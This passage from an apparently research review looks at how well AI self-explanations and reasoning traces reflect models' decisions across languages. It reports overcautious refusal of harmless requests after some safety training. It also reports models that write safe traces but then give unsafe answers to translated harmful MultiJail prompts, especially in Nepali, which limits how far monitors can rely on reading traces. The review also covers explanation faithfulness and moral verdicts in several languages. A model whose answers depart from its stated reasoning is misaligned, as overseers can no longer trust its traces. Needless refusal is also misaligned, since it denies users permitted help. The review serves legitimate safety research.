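A more serious problem for Banerjee and colleagues is that their main result could arise even if the models quoted exactly the same phrases. Lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency both mean that labels more often stayed the same when words were hidden. If the models labelled the altered inputs under the same instructions as the originals, and asking for English made their labels less sensitive to missing words in general, both scores would move in the direction the study found. Hiding random words would test for this, because labels would also survive that more often when the models were asked for English, but the study does not include such a comparison.

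The models may also have quoted fewer words when explaining in English, as Qwen did in the umbrella example. Shorter quotes would lower comprehensiveness, but they would normally lower sufficiency too, because the model would have fewer words to work from. Sufficiency rose every time, so shorter quotes are unlikely to be the only cause.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did compare important words with random ones, but they identified the important words from the models' internal workings, not from self-explanations. In 18 of 56 English tests, the supposedly important words did worse than random words. How they removed text also made a large difference. For Llama 3.2 on the inference task, the important words beat random ones 86% of the time when they deleted the rest of the text, but only 43% of the time when they replaced it with words from other examples. Banerjee and colleagues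 only replaced hidden words with a marker, so the size of their effect may depend on that choice.

Translation errors are less of a concern, because the models received the same translated inputs whichever language they explained themselves in. Bilingual annotators also judged that 86% of the sampled Bengali translations and 92% of the Chinese ones fully preserved the meaning. Translated text may still give different results from text originally written in the language. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tests, GPT-2, an old model, scored 52% on original German texts and 34% on German translations of English texts, though the two sets also differed in content.

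Banerjee and colleagues tested two models from 2024, both much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. The larger models might explain themselves more consistently. None of the tasks involved refusing a request, but the same method could work for refusals. If a model refuses a locksmith's question in Yoruba and quotes one alarming word as the reason, researchers could hide that word and see whether the model still refuses.

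### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful even if it fails the hiding test. If a model's explanation for labelling a review a complaint is that the food was cold, a reader can reasonably predict its label for another review that mentions only cold food. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this usefulness in 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

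In the test, a model reads a description, for example of a patient, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a similar case, which usually differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, and averaged the results of five predictors.

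The normalised gain is (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *b* is their accuracy with it. It measures the net share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of about 35%. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% for the smallest to 37%. The average gain was much lower for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

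Some explanations were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000 a year, citing mainly her job as a manager. It changed its answer when the woman was Black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the predictors might have got some of those cases wrong even without the explanation.

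Explanations from other models provided about 90% of the benefit of a model's own explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A plausible reason for an answer seems to be useful whichever model gives it, but the researchers take the difference as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

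Better predictors also gained less from explanations. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 12 percentage points but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 5, because Gemini could predict more of the answers without them. A person who knows the subject well might also gain little.

Evidence from messier problems is weaker. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3, for example, misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels in it. Models trained to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour got better at it, but a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign of special self-knowledge. When the researchers instead trained models to write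 free-text explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues report results only for English prompts. Their study supports the use of self-explanations in English, but does not show whether a Hindi explanation would help predictors as much, or whether an English explanation of a decision about Hindi text would help them at all. Researchers could test this by comparing how well predictors do with explanations in each language.

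### English explanations as audit records

Banerjee and colleagues recommend testing the faithfulness of explanations in the language of the input, and treating English explanations as summaries for convenience. This advice is sensible even if the size of the effect they report is uncertain. An English explanation can tell a manager roughly what a case was about, but it is poor evidence of why the model made its decision, especially when someone is contesting that decision.

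Writing an explanation in the same language as the question does not make it reliable. In Hindi fact-checking, hiding the words that Llama quoted changed its label in only 25% of examples when it explained itself in Hindi, slightly more than the 20% when it explained itself in English.

For staff who read only English, a company could have the model quote its evidence and explain itself in Hindi, then translate the result in a separate step. The request for English could not then affect which evidence the model quotes, though the translation could introduce its own errors, like the one about the missing payment. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The company should also keep the original message so that an auditor can remove the quoted words, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

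## Reasoning traces and the answers that follow them

The models that Banerjee and colleagues tested chose a label first and explained it afterwards. A reasoning model writes its trace before the answer, so the trace can help to produce the answer instead of merely justifying it. This makes traces useful for checking safety. If a model gets the burglary question in Nepali and writes in its trace that burglary is a crime and that it should refuse, a reader would expect a refusal. But the model may not act on its trace, and this may happen more often in some languages than in others.

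### The language of the trace

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each reasoning trace was in the language of the question. They tested eight open models. Six are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and two belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The researchers gave them 250 multiple-choice knowledge questions in 15 languages and 250 school mathematics problems in 11.

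Telling the models to think in the target language often failed, and they usually reasoned in English instead. On the knowledge questions in Bengali, no model wrote more than 20% of its trace in Bengali. The researchers then started each trace with a short sentence in the target language for the model to continue. This usually switched the reasoning to that language, but accuracy often fell. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The first figure in each cell is for the instruction, and the second is for the opening sentence.

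| | Share of trace in the question's language (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, English | 96 → 96 | 77 → 71 |
| Knowledge, Bengali | 0 → 90 | 69 → 52 |
| Knowledge, Swahili | 2 → 96 | 48 → 24 |
| Knowledge, Yoruba | 7 → 91 | 42 → 20 |
| Mathematics, English | 87 → 90 | 93 → 95 |
| Mathematics, Bengali | 1 → 89 | 81 → 79 |
| Mathematics, Telugu | 2 → 92 | 73 → 72 |
| Mathematics, Swahili | 4 → 87 | 62 → 48 |

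When the model reasoned in Swahili or Yoruba, it did no better than guessing on the four-option knowledge questions. In mathematics, switching to Bengali or Telugu barely lowered its accuracy, perhaps because school problems need a smaller vocabulary and fewer facts.

Some of the accuracy losses have little to do with language. R1-Llama-70B's accuracy on the Swahili mathematics problems fell from 85% to 62% when the researchers supplied the opening sentence of its traces. But the model had already written 90% of its traces in Swahili when only instructed to, so the language had hardly changed. Qwen3-32B similarly lost 18 points in Russian. Supplying the opening sentence can evidently disrupt a model's reasoning by itself. When it does, comparing the two methods overstates how much accuracy the model loses by reasoning in another language.

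### Swapping traces in mathematics

A wrong answer to a Telugu problem could come from a bad trace or from poor use of a good one. To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues gave a model a problem in one language together with the trace it had written for the same problem in another, and had it answer straight away. These are the results for R1-Qwen-14B, using traces that the researchers had started in the target language:

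| Accuracy (%) | English problem | Chinese problem | German problem | Swahili problem | Telugu problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trace | 86 | 86 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Chinese trace | 87 | 87 | 74 | 87 | 87 |
| German trace | 84 | 85 | 68 | 83 | 81 |
| Swahili trace | 33 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Telugu trace | 41 | 40 | 32 | 37 | 38 |

Accuracy depended mainly on the trace. It fell from 87% to 40% on the Chinese problems when the model had Telugu traces, and rose from 38% to 87% on the Telugu problems when the model had Chinese traces.

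The language of the problem mattered much less. Swahili traces gave 33% accuracy on English problems and 26% on Swahili ones, which leads Zhao and colleagues to suggest that a model makes better use of the same trace when the problem is in a high-resource language. The German results don't fit this, because with German traces the model solved 68% of the German problems and 83% of the Swahili ones.

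The trace matters so much partly because a mathematics trace usually contains the answer. A model that has read "so she has 7 eggs left" only needs to copy the 7. The swap therefore shows that the Telugu traces often reached the wrong number, but not how much the model used the steps leading to that number.

The language of the traces only partly explains the model's poor reasoning in Telugu. When the researchers translated the Telugu traces into English, accuracy fell slightly for problems in ten of the eleven languages. Translating the Swahili traces raised accuracy by at most 3 points. When the researchers only told the model to think in Telugu, it wrote 85% of its sentences in English, yet those traces led to correct answers only 32% to 39% of the time. The model had probably misunderstood many of the Telugu problems before it started reasoning, so a fluent English trace can be a solution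 to the wrong problem.

The pattern did not always hold on harder problems. On 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, R1-Qwen-32B solved 52% when the problem and the trace were both in English, but at most 10% when it had the English trace and the problem was in another language. The smaller R1-Qwen-7B solved 37% or 38% with English traces, whatever the language of the problem. The paper doesn't explain why the larger model did so badly. Its English traces should have contained the answers to about half the problems, so a mistake in matching traces to problems seems possible.

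### Cutting traces and inserting errors

Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests of faithfulness on the school mathematics problems. In one, they divided a trace into three equal parts, removed one part and had the model answer from the rest. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the missing steps. In the other, they changed a number in the last sentence of the trace. For example, the trace might correctly work out 12 − 5 = 7 but end with "so the answer is 9". If the model then answers 9, they treat it as relying on its trace.

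R1-Qwen-32B copied the wrong number in 12% of cases in English and 60% in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues conclude from such results that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. By their definition, the Swahili traces are therefore more faithful.

But a model that answers 7 may also be using its trace. It could have detected that the last sentence contradicts the calculation before it, which uses more of the trace than copying the 9 would. Inserting the wrong number lowered R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy in English by 16 points, but it still solved about 80% of the problems. Removing the last third of the trace lowered its accuracy by 26 points, so it did make some use of its English traces. In Swahili, the wrong number lowered accuracy by 33 points and the removal lowered it by 20.

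The results for models of different sizes also suggest that error correction is part of the explanation:

| Wrong number copied (%) | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46 | 56 | 26 | 12 |
| Swahili | 28 | 53 | 59 | 60 |
| Chinese | 69 | 71 | 54 | 59 |

In English, the two larger models copied the error much less often than the two smaller ones, as we would expect if they were better at spotting it. In Swahili, where even the 32B model solved only about half the problems, the larger models showed no such improvement.

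The Chinese results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. R1-Qwen-32B solved 87% of the Chinese problems, so it could presumably have corrected many of the errors, yet it copied 59% of them. It may have learned to check its work mainly in English. It may also have memorised some answers, since the problems come from a public English dataset that developers could have included in training. Testing the models on newly written problems would help to rule out memorisation.

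The two tests don't show that traces are generally more faithful outside English. R1-Llama-70B copied the wrong number least often in Chinese (7%, against 24% in English). When the researchers removed the last third of the trace, R1-Qwen-7B lost 43 points in English, more than in any other language.

The tests can also give conflicting results for a single model. Qwen3-14B copied the wrong number in only 7% of English cases, which suggests that it made little use of its trace. But it lost 75 points when the last third of the trace was missing, which suggests that it depended on the trace almost completely. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had seen the problems in training. That could explain why they rarely copied the wrong number, but a model that had memorised the answers should also have been able to give them with a shortened trace.

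Both tests are hard to interpret when a model's original accuracy is low. R1-Qwen-7B solved 5% of the Swahili problems, so no change to the trace could lower its accuracy by more than 5 points. In Telugu, R1-Qwen-32B scored 22 to 36 points higher no matter which third of its trace the researchers removed. Perhaps many of its Telugu traces had reached the 8,192-token limit before it could answer, and it benefited from having to answer at once.

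### Safe traces followed by unsafe answers

In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap with harmful requests. (They are a different team from the Stanford researchers who used item response theory.) They tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on the MultiJail prompts in English and six other languages, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

Reasoning models often write their traces in English even when the request is in Nepali, yet they give unsafe answers more often to Nepali requests than to English ones. The trace for a Nepali request may overlook the danger, or the model may recognise the danger and still answer unsafely. To find out which, researchers replaced the trace for each request with the one the model had written for the English version, then had the model answer in the request's original language.

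| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers, own trace (%) | Unsafe answers, trace from English request (%) | Unsafe answers after a safe trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.75 | – | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 9.21 | 10.48 | 2.54 |
| Thai | 13.33 | 11.43 | 2.86 |
| Korean | 14.92 | 15.24 | 3.81 |
| Afrikaans | 15.56 | 14.92 | 4.76 |
| Bengali | 15.87 | 16.19 | 5.71 |
| Nepali | 27.62 | 27.94 | 6.67 |

The swap barely changed the average unsafe-response rate in the six other languages, which went from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma. If the traces had fully determined the outcome, the averages would have fallen to the English rates of 11.75% for Qwen and 4.76% for Gemma.

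Nepali is the clearest case. With reasoning traces from the English requests, Qwen gave unsafe answers to 27.94% of the Nepali requests, compared with 11.75% of the English ones. If the traces came from the same English run, at least 16% of the requests got a safe answer in English but an unsafe one in Nepali after the same trace.

The last column of the table counts the cases in which the model's own trace was safe but its answer wasn't. This happened for about one of the 315 prompts in English and 21 in Nepali. Gemma's rate was 1.90% in English and 6.67% in Bengali.

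These mismatches are common enough to account for most of the gap between languages. If we subtract them from Qwen's unsafe answers, 10% to 12% of answers remain unsafe in English, Thai, Korean, Afrikaans and Bengali, compared with 21% in Nepali. The remaining unsafe answers in Nepali followed traces that were not rated safe, so the Nepali traces might have been worse. However, using the traces from the English requests did not lower the total share of unsafe answers in Nepali.

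Errors in grading or translation could produce the same pattern, because a new trace would not correct them. The original MultiJail has no Nepali or Afrikaans prompts, so those versions needed an extra translation. A check by Nepali speakers would be especially useful, because the Nepali result is much larger than the others.

### Why the two swaps had different effects

In the mathematics experiment, the researchers replaced bad traces with good ones, or the reverse. Telugu traces led to the right answer about 40% of the time, and Chinese traces almost 90%. In the safety experiment, the original traces were often in English and may have been similar to their replacements. If so, swapping them should not change much, even if the model follows its traces closely.

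The traces also differ in how much of the answer they contain. A mathematics trace normally ends with the number that the model has to give. A trace about burglary may end with a decision to refuse, but the model still has to write the refusal in Nepali. If it saw few Nepali refusals during training, it may comply instead.

The swap that Zhang and colleagues ran supports the conclusion that differences in the traces explain little of the safety gap in these six languages. It doesn't establish that traces are unimportant for safety. A closer equivalent of the mathematics experiment would be to replace safe traces with unsafe ones and count how many answers become unsafe.

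The conclusion may not extend to languages that a model understands less well. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses most often in Swahili (62.86%), which the swap did not include. If the model often misunderstands Swahili requests, as R1-Qwen-14B seems to have misunderstood Telugu mathematics problems, a trace from the English version might help much more.

### Measuring how much the answer draws on the trace

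When a language model writes a word, a mechanism called attention combines information from the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how much an answer draws on its trace. For each token of the answer, in each layer of the second half of the network, they calculated

r = ‖o_trace‖² / ‖o_all‖²

where o_all is the combined output of attention to all the earlier text and o_trace is the part that comes from the trace. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) They averaged r over the answer and the layers, then subtracted the average for the other language from the average for English. If the averages were 0.30 in English and 0.25 in Nepali, the difference would be 0.05. A positive difference, which they call the think gap score, means that the trace contributes less in the other language.

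Languages with higher scores tended to have higher unsafe-response rates. Nepali was highest on both measures for Qwen, as was Bengali for Gemma. This is only a correlation across six languages per model, and the two measures did not rank all the languages in the same order.

Low attention to the trace could have causes other than weak use of its reasoning. A Nepali answer cannot reuse words from an English trace as an English answer can, so attention to the trace might be lower in Nepali even if the model followed the reasoning equally well. Unsafe answers might also draw less on the trace because instructions for a crime need details that a safe trace leaves out, whereas a refusal can repeat the reasons in the trace.

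The paper includes a proof that a positive score goes with a lower chance of a safe answer. The proof assumes that the trace pushes the model towards safety, and does so less strongly in the other language. It therefore shows that the proposed explanation is coherent, but doesn't establish that it is correct.

Switching off parts of the model gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for rows and columns in the attention matrices, which they call neurons, that mattered more when the model had a trace. They ran 700 harmful requests that were not in the test sets, each with reasoning on and off, and measured how much disabling each neuron changed the model's internal state. They selected the neurons whose effect ranked in the top 3% with reasoning on but not with it off.

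Disabling these neurons raised Qwen's average unsafe-response rate on MultiJail from 15.46% to 31.07%, and Gemma's from 7.89% to 51.79%. It also widened the think gap score. Disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers raised the unsafe-response rates by less than 2 points and hardly changed the think gap score.

The selected neurons therefore matter for safety, but random neurons are a weak comparison because most of them have little influence on anything the model writes. A stronger test would disable neurons that are just as influential with reasoning turned off. The reported rates are also averages that include English, so they don't show whether these neurons cause the differences between languages.

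### Training answers to agree with traces

Zhang and colleagues then trained both models to make their answers agree with their traces. They used the same 700 harmful requests in the six languages other than English. For each request, the model wrote eight pairs of a trace and an answer, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each trace and each answer separately as safe, unsafe or invalid. A pair received a reward of 1 if both parts were safe or both were unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Training changed only the selected neurons, making pairs more likely if they scored above the average for their group of eight.

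The table compares the original models with models trained on the selected neurons and models trained the same way on random neurons. The refusal rates come from XSTest, an English test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| | Qwen3-8B: original | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Gemma 4 12B: original | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, MultiJail (%) | 15.46 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 7.89 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
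| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | 4.4 | 52.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 46.8 | 4.8 |
| Refusals of harmful requests (%) | 77.0 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 89.0 |

Training on the random neurons reduced unsafe answers almost as much, but it made the models refuse about half of the harmless requests. The choice of neurons therefore mattered mainly for avoiding over-refusal. Because XSTest is in English, these results don't show whether the trained models refuse harmless questions in Bengali or Nepali.

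The method also did better than the seven alternatives in the paper. On the MultiJail prompts in English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, Qwen's average unsafe-response rate fell to 1.90%, compared with 3.49% for the best alternative. The training also raised Qwen's average score on school mathematics in five languages from 85% to 89%.

The improvement extended to languages not used in training. Qwen's unsafe-response rate in Swahili fell from 62.86% to 1.27%. Gemma improved less, from 8.25% to 3.49% in Swahili and from 10.79% to 8.57% in Javanese.

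Better agreement between traces and answers can't fully explain the drop in unsafe responses. In English, Qwen's unsafe-response rate fell from 11.75% to 0.63%, but only 0.24% of its responses were initially unsafe answers after safe traces, so correcting all of them would have left the rate above 11%. The traces must have become safer too, or the model must have started refusing regardless of its trace.

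The training data may explain this. All the requests were harmful, and the models probably began with a safe trace and a safe answer for most of them. These pairs would have received most of the rewards, so the training would have mostly reinforced refusals. The reward does not favour safety, because a model that planned a crime and then explained how to commit it would also receive a 1. Zhang and colleagues chose this reward to avoid teaching the models to refuse too much. It could make answers less safe in a model whose traces were mostly unsafe.

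After training, the think gap score fell by about half for both models. This is consistent with answers drawing more on their traces, but it could also be because the models refused more often. The paper illustrates the improved agreement with examples in Korean and Thai. A new count of unsafe answers that follow safe traces would be better evidence.

### Reading traces to check safety

If a safety team read only the traces, flagged every one that isn't safe, and made the same judgments as the LLM judge, it would miss about 1 of Qwen's 37 unsafe answers in English, 18 of 50 in Bengali and 21 of 87 in Nepali. With Gemma it would miss 6 of 15 in English and 21 of 35 in Bengali. The team therefore needs to check the answers as well, which for Nepali requires someone who reads the language, a translation or an LLM judge.

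Traces can still be useful. In the same example, the team would catch about three-quarters of Qwen's unsafe answers in Nepali without reading any Nepali, as long as the traces were in English. It would also have to watch for traces in which the model misunderstands the request, because if the model takes a question about burglary as one about visiting a neighbour, the trace could look safe.

A reasoning trace in English doesn't help a user who can't read English. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) account for this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In their measure, an LLM judge scores each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user can follow it) and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A trace entirely in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, and one that mixes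 languages gets 2. In one of their examples, a clear German solution to an English geometry question scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

They chose this strict rule because they assume the first person to check a trace is the user who wrote the prompt. They also think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. But they acknowledge that the rule may not suit translation tasks or models that mainly reason in one language, and say a later version could accept any high-resource language.

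When the researchers only told Qwen3-14B to think in Bengali, it reasoned in English on most Bengali mathematics problems, so those traces would score close to 0 by this rule. Starting the traces in Bengali would raise the score considerably. It lowered accuracy by only 2 points on the mathematics problems, but by 17 points on the Bengali knowledge questions. The legibility score would not reflect that 17-point loss, because Emmons and colleagues grade only the traces that lead to correct answers. Changing the reasoning language might also affect, for example, a model's moral verdicts.

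Emmons and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and all five scored above 97% for legibility. The test questions were mostly in English, so a model that always reasons in English would have done well. DeepSeek-R1 lost some points because it occasionally switched to Chinese.

A legibility score of 0 can mean that the trace is gibberish or that it is clear but in another language, and the two cases cause different problems for a safety team. Nobody can read gibberish, but English-speaking staff can read an English trace for a Nepali request, even if the user cannot. Reporting the trace's language separately from its clarity would tell staff and users whether they can read it. Neither legibility nor coverage measures whether the answer follows the plan in the trace, and Emmons and colleagues note that detecting a safe plan followed by a harmful answer requires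 a separate test.

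## Moral verdicts and the reasons given for them

Moral dilemmas reveal more than refusals do about how a model weighs competing considerations, because each side has reasons in its favour. The model has to give a verdict and a reason, so researchers can compare its verdicts across languages and check each verdict against the reason given for it.

Models also rarely refuse to judge everyday dilemmas. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) asked models whether people had behaved badly in stories they told about their own lives, and got a usable verdict on at least 90% of the stories in every condition. Refusals are a bigger problem with the life-and-death dilemmas used in earlier work.

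### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In a trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill one group unless someone steers it into another. Moral Machine, an online experiment, adapted this to a self-driving car with failed brakes and collected about 40 million answers from over 200 countries about whom the car should spare. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared those answers with the choices of 19 models. They wrote 460 scenarios and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages.

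For each model and language, they calculated how often the model spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then measured the distance between these six shares and the human ones:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m is the model's share and h is the human share, so the distance runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, had an overall distance below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was furthest from the human respondents, mainly because its preferences were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it always spared people over pets, whereas the respondents sometimes spared the pet.

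The distance varied between languages, but for most models it had no clear link to how many people speak the language. Llama 3.1 70B's distance was 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues take the lack of a clear link as evidence that models are not biased against low-resource languages. However, some widely spoken languages are low-resource, so the test could have missed such a bias.

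GPT-3 refused to answer 12.1% of the time, and newer models refused much more often, especially when the choice was between men and women. To get an answer, the researchers began the model's reply with words to the effect that the car should save one of the groups. The choices they recorded may therefore differ from what an ordinary user would have seen.

### Crossing the language of the story with the language of the reasoning

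In a standard test, the dilemma and the model's reasoning are in the same language. If the verdict changes between English and Chinese, the model may have read the dilemma differently or reasoned about it differently. Li and colleagues separated these two possibilities by also testing mixed conditions, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning.

In one of their dilemmas, a man's girlfriend is pregnant. She is a recovering addict, and they have been together for six months. His wealthy parents will support her financially only if she takes a paternity test. A model working entirely in English condemned the parents, and working entirely in Chinese it supported them. The mixed conditions show which change mattered:

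| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | Condemns the parents | Supports the parents |
| Story in Chinese | Condemns the parents | Supports the parents |

The verdict changes across columns but not across rows, so in this case it followed the language of the reasoning. The stated priorities also changed, from equality in English to loyalty in Chinese.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and on 1,048 dilemmas that they adapted from a Chinese benchmark. They used language models to translate each set into the other language, and told the tested models which language to reason in. Nine models completed all four conditions, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Of the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to,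 and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick do not produce reasoning traces.

Let Y(s, r) be the share of stories in which a model judges the author to be in the wrong, where s is the language of the story and r the language of the reasoning. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are

reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|)

story effect = ½ × (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|)

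On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 percentage points across the nine models and the story effect averaged 3.5. The effects were almost the same on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient. They were already more lenient than Reddit users, who blamed the author in 53.6% of the Reddit stories, while the models did so in 39.6% on average.

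### What the two-to-one ratio leaves out

These effects are net shifts, so verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts changed, and by that measure the two factors look much more alike. The table gives averages for the nine models.

| | Net shift, Reddit (points) | Verdicts changed, Reddit (%) | Net shift, Chinese set (points) | Verdicts changed, Chinese set (%) |
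|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the story's language | 3.5 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 16.1 |
| Changing the reasoning language | 7.2 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 13.1 |

Translating the story made some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, while about two-thirds of the changes from switching the reasoning to Chinese were towards leniency. The reasoning language therefore has more effect on a model's overall severity, but the story's language matters at least as much for the verdict on a particular dilemma.

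Some of these changes may have little to do with language. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they can't say how many verdicts would change on a repeat run. Rewording could also change verdicts. When Jin and colleagues reworded their trolley problems without changing the language, two Llama 3 models made the same choice for any two versions only 81% of the time. Those models are older and the task is different, but translation also rewords the whole story. Li and colleagues could check this by paraphrasing their stories in English and counting how many verdicts change.

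The ratio also depends heavily on a few models. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Reddit stories with eight of the models, translating with Google Translate instead of a language model, and again found that the reasoning effect was the larger of the two (7.8 points against 3.4). The reasoning effect was 27.9 points for Baidu's Ernie 4.5, 10.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.7 for Nemotron Nano, but for each of the other five models, the two effects were within about a point of each other.

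This replication is also a useful check because some of the original figures conflict. In one table, Grok blamed the author in 34% of English stories when it reasoned in English, and in 54% when it reasoned in Chinese. At least 19% of its verdicts must therefore have changed, but the figure in another table is 12%.

The instruction to reason in Chinese, which read in part "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", also gave the model a persona. Ernie's results suggest that this may have affected its verdicts. On the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie always reasoned in Chinese, even when told to reason in English. Yet it blamed the author in 43.6% of them when told to reason in English, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese, so the language of the trace can't explain the difference.

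Li and colleagues tried to remove the persona effect by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. Ernie's verdicts then differed from its English ones on 36.7% of the 30 stories, down from 50%. Qwen's and Claude's also differed less often, but only by about one story each.

The translations sometimes changed the setting as well. Li and colleagues had asked for natural, colloquial Chinese with cultural adaptation where appropriate, so in one story YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link. A model could reasonably infer that the family lived in China. With these translations, models were 5.6 points more lenient when working entirely in Chinese than when working entirely in English. With Google's translations they were 2.6 points more lenient, though the difference between the two figures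 could be due to chance.

### Verdicts in six languages

A change of verdict doesn't show which verdict is better. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares models' judgments with human judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its 2026 revision covers 13 open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

Farid and colleagues used four benchmarks of moral dilemmas with human judgments. Two were in English and one was in Chinese, and they machine-translated these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because speakers of each language had provided and judged the dilemmas. They scored the models with weighted F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that takes account of both possible answers.

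| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on UniMoral | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that models judge best in English even when their judgments are compared with native ones in each language. Translation errors can't explain the gaps between languages, but differences in difficulty might, because UniMoral uses different dilemmas for each language and the test included only 194 per language.

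Moral disagreement alone can't explain the low Hindi score. Each dilemma offers two actions, so random guessing would score roughly 0.5. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi, and two scored 0.13. A model would get 0.13 if it gave the same answer every time and matched the human majority on 29% of the dilemmas. Failing to answer in the required format could also lower the score. In one example from another benchmark, the model's Hindi response had no usable verdict.

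The other two models, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.3-70B, scored 0.79 and 0.70 in Hindi, about the same as their 0.77 and 0.72 in English, so the Hindi dilemmas were not too hard for every model. The average gap between English and Hindi is probably due more to how well most of these models can do the task in Hindi than to their moral views.

The results on the Chinese benchmark are also less informative than they look. Models matched Chinese judgments no better in Chinese than in English or Russian, but they hardly tracked those judgments in any language. Average scores in all three were close to 0.5, about what guessing would score, because the benchmark pairs each situation with either the right or the wrong action.

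Comparing a model's verdicts across languages does not require deciding whose judgment is correct. On the benchmarks originally written in English, models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish on 18% of items, and in English and Chinese on 21%. These figures are close to the share of verdicts that changed when Li and colleagues translated their stories.

### Similar reasons with different verdicts

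Farid and colleagues then compared the reasons given by one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest average score, and found that they varied less than the verdicts. Llama 3.3-70B, acting as judge, rated how much each explanation drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, had the largest share of the total weight in five of the six languages, at 38% to 56%. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, had the largest share, at 38%.

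This model's reasoning was mostly utilitarian in English, Arabic and Russian, but it was less successful in Russian. Its UniMoral score was 0.90 in English and Arabic and 0.52 in Russian.

The prompts may have caused some of this similarity. Many named an ethical approach for the model to use, and one Hindi prompt told the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. The Hindi exception may partly reflect the model's trouble with the task. The model stated a reasoned decision in only 47% of its Hindi explanations, compared with 68% in English, and its UniMoral score in Hindi was 0.34.

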